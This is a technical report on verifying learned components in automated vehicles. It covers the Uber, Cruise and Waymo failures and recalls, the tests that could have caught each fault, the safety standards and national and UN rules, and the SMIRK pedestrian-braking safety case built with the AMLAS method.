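In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour and could have stopped in just over three seconds by braking at 6 metres per second squared. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. When it recognised the danger, it delayed braking for a second to guard against false alarms.

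The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber told the investigators that it had changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and had removed the one-second delay. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, so there is little record of how the corrected software performed.

Testing the detector on single images would have counted the misclassifications but missed the lost tracking history, which was a fault in the code that runs after the detector. A metamorphic test could have found that fault by replaying a pedestrian's track, changing only the class halfway through, and checking that the pedestrian's estimated speed and direction stayed the same.

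On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The car then began to pull over, as its software required after a collision. Because it had not detected that she was underneath, it dragged her 6 metres, reaching 11 kilometres an hour, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, whose analysis FreightWaves summarises, also found earlier errors. The software did not recognise that someone in the next lane was about to be hit, and it lost track of her after the impact.

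Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In its filing, Cruise attributed the dragging to the software that detects collisions and chooses the response, and said it had changed that software so that the car would stay where it was in a similar case. The company never rebuilt a large driverless service, so the change was little tested on the road. A company's own account of a failure can also be seriously incomplete, as Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

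Scenario searches often end a run at the first collision, so they could not have exposed the second stage. To test for it, the tester would have to start a closed-loop run just after an impact, with a person under or beside the car, and require the car not to move.

### A new predictor and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop or slow for such buses and then drive on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its software already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. These features caused no such behaviour until the 20 August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes determined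 that the waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

The failure therefore involved both prediction and planning. Waymo did not report whether the new predictor was less accurate than the old one. The new predictor could have been more accurate on average and still have triggered a planning rule that rarely applied before. Displacement error would probably not have revealed the problem, since a stopped bus hardly moves. Rerunning stored school-bus scenarios in closed loop with the new predictor and the existing planner would have been a much better test. The scenarios would need to include long stops and approaches from several directions. In the incident that led NHTSA to open its inquiry, the car came from a side street to the right of the bus.

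Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, after the rate of such events rose, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The updated cars prioritize staying stopped for a bus over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

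Waymo cars passed school buses illegally again after the update that was meant to fix the problem. Austin's school police reported that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students and had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had failed, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, a period that includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the later incidents. The repair may have been incomplete, or a different fault may produce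 the same behaviour.

### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour (64 kilometres an hour). Waymo wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by NHTSA, that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covers 3,791 vehicles that may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

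This suggests a planning failure more than a perception failure, because the car had already detected the water. But "potentially untraversable" is also consistent with a perception error. If the perception system gave a low probability that the water was deep, slowing down may have been the planned response. A tester could distinguish the two by giving the planner a flooded lane that is certainly impassable and checking whether the car stops before it. At 64 kilometres an hour on a wet road, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop, so the test should include water that first becomes visible from farther away than that and water that first becomes visible from closer. If the planner passes, the next step is to test the depth estimate on recordings of real floods.

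Waymo's first remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the software reacts to water. NHTSA replied that the company still had to describe a remedy in an amended report.

The restriction soon proved insufficient. In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in Dallas and five other cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2025). A restriction like this needs its own tests. For example, a tester could replay past storms and count the streets that flooded before the weather controls would have closed them to the cars.

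### Construction zones and closed lanes

The June 2026 recall followed 13 incidents. In Phoenix in April, six cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the Bay Area incidents the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

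The first would be a planning failure and the second a perception failure, so the filing does not show which component failed in the Bay Area. In Phoenix, according to the filing, the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which suggests a perception failure. But a complete list of planned closures would have kept the cars off those ramps even if perception had missed every sign.

A passenger's account does not show which component failed either. Elliot Slade, who rode through a Bay Area construction zone in May, said there were signs and lights and that the car sped up, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A car might speed up because its software has not recognised the zone, or because it is moving away from something the software rates as more dangerous.

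Waymo could tell whether recognition or planning failed by repeating the drive in a simulator, giving the planner the true positions of the cones and the closed lane, and checking whether the car still entered the construction zone. Waymo may have done this, but its amended 2 July filing to NHTSA does not include such a result. The remedy covers both possibilities, because it improves recognition, gives construction zones more priority, and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It started updating the cars on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

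By autumn, Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. In one, on 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, noting that the failures had recurred after corrective action for the May incidents (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

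Three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November, three days after Waymo narrowed its operating conditions so that its cars would encounter fewer closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It described the circumstances as unusual and reported no collisions or injuries. It was still working on the repair and had stopped using all US freeways in the meantime (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

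Waymo has not publicly identified the function that failed in the autumn. Tests on the May recordings could confirm that the software now handled those closures, but not that it handled others. A stronger test would exclude some types of closure from development, vary their cone spacing, signs and surrounding traffic, and use them only to evaluate the finished update.

### An officer hidden by traffic

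Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car-news site AutoSpies. A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same event. It lists the location as Austin and the speed as 8 miles an hour (13 kilometres an hour), and records no injuries.

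The car evidently recognised the officer's signal at first, since it stopped. The software probably either did not retain the instruction once the officer was out of view or gave it too little weight. Apollo's traffic-light code handles a similar gap by using the last known colour. A suitable metamorphic test runs the scene twice, once with the officer always visible and once with a passing lorry blocking the view of the officer. The car should wait in both runs.

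Waymo finished updating its whole fleet's software on 6 November, less than two weeks before it filed the recall. That was too short a time to show whether the repair works.

### Was the faulty function learned?

Two earlier Waymo filings are more specific about components. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, and a second Waymo car hit the same truck several minutes later. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo acknowledged that its software may have predicted the truck's motion incorrectly. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, but the two failures were not independent, because both cars had the same fault and met the same truck. Prediction tests with unusual combinations of heading and movement could have exposed the error.

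The other filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), concerns a Waymo car that hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. The crash required four conditions: perception gave the pole a low "damage score" (presumably an estimate of the harm from hitting it), the map lacked a hard road edge beside the pole, the pole was in the car's path, and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid. A test set that covers every pair of these conditions could still miss the case where all four hold. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

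Companies rarely disclose in their filings whether the faulty function was learned. Waymo does not mention a neural network, training data or retraining in any of its five filings from 2024 to June 2026. Its predictor is probably learned, judging by the company's general descriptions of its software, but the priority the software gave to clearing the way for a bus could be a hand-written rule, a trained preference or a mixture. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether engineers corrected a rule or retrained a network. Retraining would have required them to repeat far more tests.

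In the table, "inferred" means that neither the company nor investigators named that function as the source of the failure. Every entry in the last column is inferred, because none of the companies published the tests that the faulty software had passed.

| Case | Function | Stated cause | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Classification, tracking and prediction | Safety driver's inattention; investigators also described the software faults | Change an object's class during a track |
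| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Collision detection and response | Software chose to pull over when it should have stayed put | Closed-loop runs that start after an impact |
| Waymo, towed truck, 2023 | Prediction | Wrong prediction of the truck's motion | Prediction tests with unusual vehicle movements |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Perception and map | Low damage score and no mapped road edge, in combination with the pole's position | Combinations of four or more conditions |
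| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Prediction and planning | New prediction method led the car to clear the way for other vehicles | Closed-loop regression tests of predictor and planner together |
| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | Planning (inferred) | Car slowed for detected water but did not stop | Planner test with water known to be impassable |
| Waymo, construction zones, Phoenix, 2026 | Perception (inferred) | Cars did not recognise ramp closure signs | Recorded and altered images of closure signs |
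| Waymo, construction zones, Bay Area, 2026 | Perception, planning or both (inferred) | Zone not recognised and/or other hazards given priority | Repeat the drive with the true closure as input |
| Waymo, closed lanes, 2026 | Unknown | None in Waymo's public statements | Closed-loop tests on types of closure held back from development |
| Waymo, police hand signals, 2026 | Memory of the signal, or planning (inferred) | Car moved off after losing sight of the officer | Hide the officer partway through a closed-loop run |

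## What do standards and regulators require of learned components?

Standards for automated driving describe what a developer should show about a learned component, but they rarely specify which test to use or the score needed to pass. Laws mostly set requirements for the whole vehicle.

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis at up to 50 kilometres an hour on city streets, including at night. A taxi at that speed needs about 28 metres to stop, including a one-second delay, so the company requires its perception system to report every visible pedestrian ahead from at least 30 metres away. Several standards each cover a different way the system could fail to meet this requirement. The standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract makes them binding.

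### Malfunctions: ISO 26262

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. In the taxi, for example, the camera could keep sending the same picture, or a memory fault could change one of the network's parameters.

The developer rates each hazard by the severity of the harm (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters (up to 4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (up to 3). The sum of the ratings determines the safety integrity level, with 7 giving level A, 8 giving B, 9 giving C and 10 giving D. A frozen camera could kill a pedestrian (3), the taxi often drives at night (4), and it has no driver to step in (3), so the hazard gets level D.

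The level determines which methods the standard recommends. For level D software, it highly recommends branch coverage and a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The two measures require different tests for Apollo's lidar filter, which keeps a cluster only if its confidence and number of points both meet set limits. Branch coverage takes two tests, one with a cluster that the filter keeps and one with a cluster that it discards. MC/DC also requires showing that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: a cluster that meets both limits, one that fails only on confidence, and one that fails only on the number of points.

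These measures depend on readable code, so testers cannot use them to find out much about what the network has learned. Fault injection, which the standard also lists, works better. Testers can deliberately alter stored parameters and check that the car detects the change and stops safely.

ISO 26262 also has a numerical target for random hardware failures, which at level D is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. This target does not apply to the network's own errors, which can occur when the hardware is working and the network computes exactly what its parameters specify. For example, a detector that misses one pedestrian in a million encounters, and meets 100 an hour, makes one such error every 10,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the hardware limit.

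### Hazards when nothing is broken: ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (2022) covers this second kind of failure. *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard's subject as functional insufficiencies, either in what engineers intended the system to do or in how they built it. A network that rarely detects dark coats in rain has such an insufficiency. Rain at night is a triggering condition because it turns this weakness into dangerous behaviour.

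The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person in a light coat under a street lamp, detected at 60 metres | A person in a dark coat in rain, detected at 20 metres |
| Unknown | A person in an unusual costume that nobody has tested, whom the network would detect | A person behind the spray of a street-cleaning lorry, whom the network would miss and nobody has thought to test |

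For known hazardous scenarios, the developer has to change the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. The company could retrain the network, add an infrared camera or make the taxi drive more slowly. At 40 kilometres an hour, the taxi can stop in just under 20 metres, so limiting it to that speed on rainy nights would resolve the dark-coat scenario without changing the network. Testers would then repeat the scenario to check that the change works.

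Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to test, since nobody can write a test for a situation they haven't thought of. The developer has to search for them and argue that few remain. The standard lists options such as randomly varied inputs, long test drives and experience from cars already on the road. The developer chooses among them, sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and works out how much testing would support the claim that the criterion is met. The rule of three is one way to do that calculation.

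The Good–Turing estimate, which the standard does not require, is a simple way to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Suppose night drives produce 400 late detections, which engineers sort by cause, and 12 of the causes occur only once. The estimate is that 12/400, or 3%, of future late detections will have a cause not yet on the list. This figure depends on how finely the engineers divide the causes, and it leaves out pedestrians whom neither the car nor the people checking the recordings noticed.

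### Data, requirements and evaluation: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of the two older standards to AI elements, such as a neural network and the data used to develop it. It covers wrong outputs from a working network as well as software errors and hardware faults. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full international standard.

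Its requirements part covers how engineers derive requirements for the network from those for the vehicle. The 30-metre rule, for example, applies to the whole perception system. If the tracker needs three detections in a row at 10 pictures a second, the taxi travels another 2.8 metres between the first detection and the third. The network must therefore first detect the pedestrian from about 33 metres away, and do so again in each of the next two pictures. Engineers also have to define the inputs for which this should hold, such as how dark the street may be and how much of the pedestrian may be hidden.

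Under the specification, engineers specify, build, check and maintain a dataset much as they would software. For the taxi, the data specification could state how many different people in dark clothing the recordings must contain, at which distances and on how many streets, and how accurate the labels must be. Test data must be independent of training data. If the same pedestrian appears in both, the network may detect her because her coat was in the training data.

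Evaluation covers the network by itself and then together with the code around it. The developer also has to analyse the causes of errors, plan how to monitor the network in service and put the evidence into an assurance argument. The developer has to justify its own choice of pass marks and test methods, since none of these requirements sets a pass mark, such as 99% recall, or makes metamorphic tests, attacks or proofs compulsory.

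### The whole argument: UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, requires a safety case for the complete automated product. It lists many subjects that the case must address, including machine learning, and developers must explain why they left out any required subject. Someone independent of the development team then assesses the case. An assessor could reject the taxi company's case because all its night recordings come from one well-lit district, even if the detector scores very well on them. UL 4600 does not state how many districts would be enough.

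ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and testing Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It succeeds ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report that described several test settings: replaying recorded sensor data, closed-loop simulation, benches with the real computing hardware, closed tracks and public roads. A company can use this list to divide up the work. For example, it could replay night recordings through the detector, simulate a pedestrian stepping into the road and repeat some of those simulated runs on a track with a dummy. But the list doesn't determine how many runs each setting needs.

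The table shows where the standards specify methods for the night-time requirement.

| Document | Methods it names | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Code coverage, fault injection, code analysis | How to test what the network has learned |
| ISO 21448 | Tests of triggering conditions, random variation, long drives | Scenarios, acceptable risk, amount of driving |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Checks of data, tests of the network alone and integrated | Metrics, size of the dataset, pass mark |
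| UL 4600 | Independent assessment of the safety case | Nearly all test methods and pass marks |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Simulation, track and road tests | How to combine them, number of runs |

### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It voted on two texts with the same requirements because countries belong to two agreements. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Parties to this agreement accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the text under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals.

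Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the 62 parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object within six months. If adopted, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that under the 1998 agreement, each country starts its own process to bring the rules into national law, and may decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

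Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes the safety case as the centre of the rules. A manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, a description of the operational design domain, credible simulation tools, a data recorder and a process for reporting problems on the road. The driving requirements are qualitative. For example, the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. That includes a pedestrian at night, but the draft specifies no detection distance, detection rate or type of sensor. Under the draft, authorities can ask for demonstrations and more tests if the evidence does not convince them.

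Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the UN texts deliberately rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on management systems, safety cases and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of UN meeting records, includes these remarks. A late amendment proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

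The rules require performance at least as good as that of a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This standard leaves room for interpretation. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply it, using either a model of a reference driver or a description of good behaviour. The reaction delay a manufacturer chooses for its reference driver could decide whether a collision counts as a failure, as in other checks of whether a collision was avoidable.

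### The European Union, China and the United Kingdom

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, with a consolidated version dated 24 March 2026, sets binding EU rules for the type approval of fully automated vehicles. In type approval, an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The 2022 text combines an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept, an audit of its safety management, physical tests, checks on simulation tools and reporting from cars in service. The EU's AI Act sets data-quality requirements for high-risk AI, but it applies to type-approved vehicles only indirectly, in that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

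China is preparing mandatory national standards that build on the UN text. They will contain more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The state news site China.org.cn reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) that the drafting was complete and the approval process had begun by late June. The standards will include standardised test scenarios, so they may leave developers less choice than the UN rules.

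In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles under the Act must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government intends to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The detailed rules under the Act will determine how much evidence about components a company has to submit.

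### The United States and "behavioral competencies"

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a model before sale. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that federal safety standards mainly assume a human driver. NHTSA can investigate and order recalls, but it has no standard for how well an automated system must drive.

In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described a plan to change this. The agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (Bloomberg). Morrison wanted a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends. The agency also announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes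 Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

The plan is at an early stage. NHTSA had planned to issue a first request for comments in October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, lists an October proposal on lamps for automated vehicles and a research workshop in December, but no request for comments on competencies. Meanwhile, the agency is regulating through exemptions and recalls. In July it exempted Zoox's robotaxis from parts of eight standards on equipment such as wipers, lamps and brakes, and kept the power to set conditions on where and how they operate. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the transport department has also asked Congress to require safety management systems.

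NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking for ordinary cars is an example of an objective test. It specifies track runs towards a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness. A similar test would give a robotaxi company a definite standard to meet, but engineers could tune a network to the published dummy, clothing and speeds. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing ranges and picking the exact values at random on the day of the test.

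A system whose results vary between runs is also harder to be certain about. Even a taxi that fails in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

None of these laws sets a separate pass mark for a pedestrian detector. They differ in what an authority examines.

| Rules | Tests of the vehicle | Evidence from inside the system |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Track, road and simulation | Safety case and audits, with the company choosing the component evidence |
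| European Union | Tests before approval | Safety concept, audit and checks on simulation tools |
| China, planned | Standardised scenarios | Likely to follow the UN rules, with more detail |
| Great Britain | Safe and legal driving | Depends on the detailed rules |
| United States, planned | Repeatable tests of behaviour | None required so far, although NHTSA can demand information in investigations |

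### Should the rules look inside?

Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher, praised the UN rules as "technology neutral and use-case agnostic" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). There are good reasons to be neutral. If the law required every pedestrian detector to reach 99% recall at 30 metres, a company with an end-to-end network might have no list of pedestrians to measure. It could add one for the test, but the network might make little use of it when driving, just as UniAD's planner makes little use of its detections. A company with a modular system could meet the limit even if its detector missed the same people in every image.

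Rules about design also become outdated as designs change. NHTSA is proposing to drop its requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. That requirement made sense only while every car had a driver. A rule about detection scores could become outdated in the same way.

But vehicle tests alone can't show that vehicles are as safe as companies claim. By the rule of three, 50 night-time runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The taxi company might need a rate of one in a million, which is 60,000 times lower. So the authority also has to rely on the company's own evidence, much of which concerns components.

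Authorities are not well prepared to judge evidence about learned components. Britain's representative told the World Forum that several UN vehicle regulations require a functional-safety assessment, but that there is no UN framework for assessing AI inside a safety-critical system, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In an earlier UN discussion, France's expert stressed the importance of being able to check that AI systems work properly, and the car makers' association OICA accepted that a new version of approved AI software needs approval before deployment (minutes on GlobalAutoRegs). Component evidence would be particularly useful for that approval, because it can show what a retrained network does differently before anyone has driven many miles with it. The recalls also show that a car's behavior is often not enough to identify which component failed.

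A rule can require evidence about components without favouring a particular design if it ties the evidence to the company's own claims. A company that argues that its camera and lidar rarely miss the same pedestrian would have to submit data on how often that happens. A company with an end-to-end network would have to show that removing a pedestrian from the scene changes the planned path. The UN's safety-case approach would allow such a requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has asked for authority to prepare amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

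## What would a complete verification argument for one component contain?

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case but let the developer choose the evidence about each learned component. Companies keep most of that evidence private, so the clearest example of a complete argument is from a research project. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking function whose code, data, test results and safety case are public.

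SMIRK is a Level 1 function, so a human drives and SMIRK only brakes for pedestrians. It exists only in a commercial simulator, Pro-SiVIC, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, warns that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. But its main learned component is a camera network that detects pedestrians, and a driverless taxi needs one too. SMIRK works in four steps:

1. A simulated radar detects an object, and code calculates the time to collision.
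2. If that time is under 4 seconds, a YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If the network finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
4. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

### The AMLAS method

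The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method's six stages produce 34 items of evidence, including documents and datasets.

| Stage | What the developer has to show | SMIRK's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the component must do for the vehicle to be safe | Hazard workshop, system description, ODD |
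| 2. Requirements | The network's requirements follow from the vehicle's | Numerical limits, formal inspection |
| 3. Data | The data suit those requirements | Data specification, automated checks |
| 4. Training | The network and its settings are a sound choice | Development log, internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on data that had no influence on its training | Tests by engineers from another company |
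| 6. Deployment | The component still meets them inside the whole system | Simulated drives, log of known errors |

Each stage ends with a written argument that links a claim to its evidence. In stage 5, for example, the claim that the network meets its requirements depends on smaller claims, including that the testers were independent and that the verification data were sufficient. An assessor who rejects one of these can see which conclusions no longer hold.

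AMLAS covers networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). That includes most detectors and path predictors, but not a planner that learns by trial and error in a simulator.

### From hazard to numbers

The SMIRK team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. That can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it. The vehicle requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

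The team split this into two requirements for the component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under 4 seconds, and it must reject inputs that do not resemble its training data. The team then set numerical limits on misses, false detections, position errors and processing speed.

The numerical targets are the weakest part of this argument. Borg and colleagues took the main one, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted most of the others from earlier research. They checked that the 93% target was workable for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable collision rate.

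The requirements also need checking. Reviewers from the partner organisations each read the specification independently and then compared their findings. The overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many problems they all missed. If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 problems are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the two have found 25, so about five remain.

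### Data requirements

The data specification turns these requirements into properties that engineers can check. The images must show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, from every angle, and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 kilometres an hour. Each label box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% too large in any dimension. A table links every data requirement to the network requirements it supports.

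The team generated all the images in the simulator. They ran eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, with different speeds, angles and distances. They also ran five basic shapes, such as cones and pyramids, through 20 scenarios each to test for ghost braking. They trained the network on only three of the human figures. They kept a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker out of development entirely, so that the final tests would show how the network performs on new figures.

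### What the tests found

The table gives the results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

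The first row understates the network's accuracy because Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The network detected the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one within 80 metres, and in 98.0% when combined with the monitor. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, below the limit of 50.

The paper concludes that the version with the monitor meets every requirement, but that version does not meet the fourth one as written. The specification allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, and 2.3% did. The results section uses a limit of 3% instead, without giving a reason. The network alone meets the fourth requirement but makes twice as many false detections as the specification permits, so neither version meets all the requirements.

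Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 extra misses happened within 50 metres. Based on the separate results for men, women and children, 92% of these misses involved the construction worker. The monitor probably rejected him because his work clothes looked unlike the casual and business clothes of the three training figures.

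This tradeoff may be defensible for driver assistance, since the driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses. A driverless taxi has no driver to do this, so nine extra misses for every false detection removed would be far too many.

The team then tested the complete system in 38 simulated scenarios, and again with random changes of up to 10% in their settings. SMIRK never braked for a basic shape. It started to brake in all 25 original scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. The other two also count as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK starts to brake.

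In one of those two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at 15.99. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK braked but barely reduced the speed. The short distance alone does not explain this. If the pedestrian ran at 3 metres per second and the car braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start, the impact speed would have been about 6 metres per second.

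The choice of scenarios also has a gap. The paper states that the 25 scenarios cover every pair of conditions, but six pedestrian figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can contain only one of them. The listed scenarios include 21 of the 30 pairs. The missing pairs include the construction worker walking directly towards the car.

The team kept a log of known errors, as AMLAS requires. It includes errors involving distant children, who fill only a few pixels, and people at the edge of the image. With the monitor active, SMIRK missed 22% of the people only partly in view.

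### How far the conclusion reaches

Borg and colleagues argue that their evidence is enough to show that the component is safe within its ODD. The ODD is a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 kilometres an hour. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The pedestrian must also be upright, so SMIRK is not designed to detect someone who has fallen.

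SMIRK operates only in the simulator where it is tested, so the argument does not have to address a gap between simulation and the real world. A version for real cars would need new data and deployment evidence, as the team acknowledges. The verification set contains more than 200,000 images but only three people, so it is weak evidence of how SMIRK would perform with anyone else.

The evidence on ghost braking is even narrower. The simulated scenes contain only what a script adds, and the scripts added only basic shapes, whereas a real road also has dogs, bushes and life-size figures on posters. The team also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, so the tests show little about how a real radar would behave.

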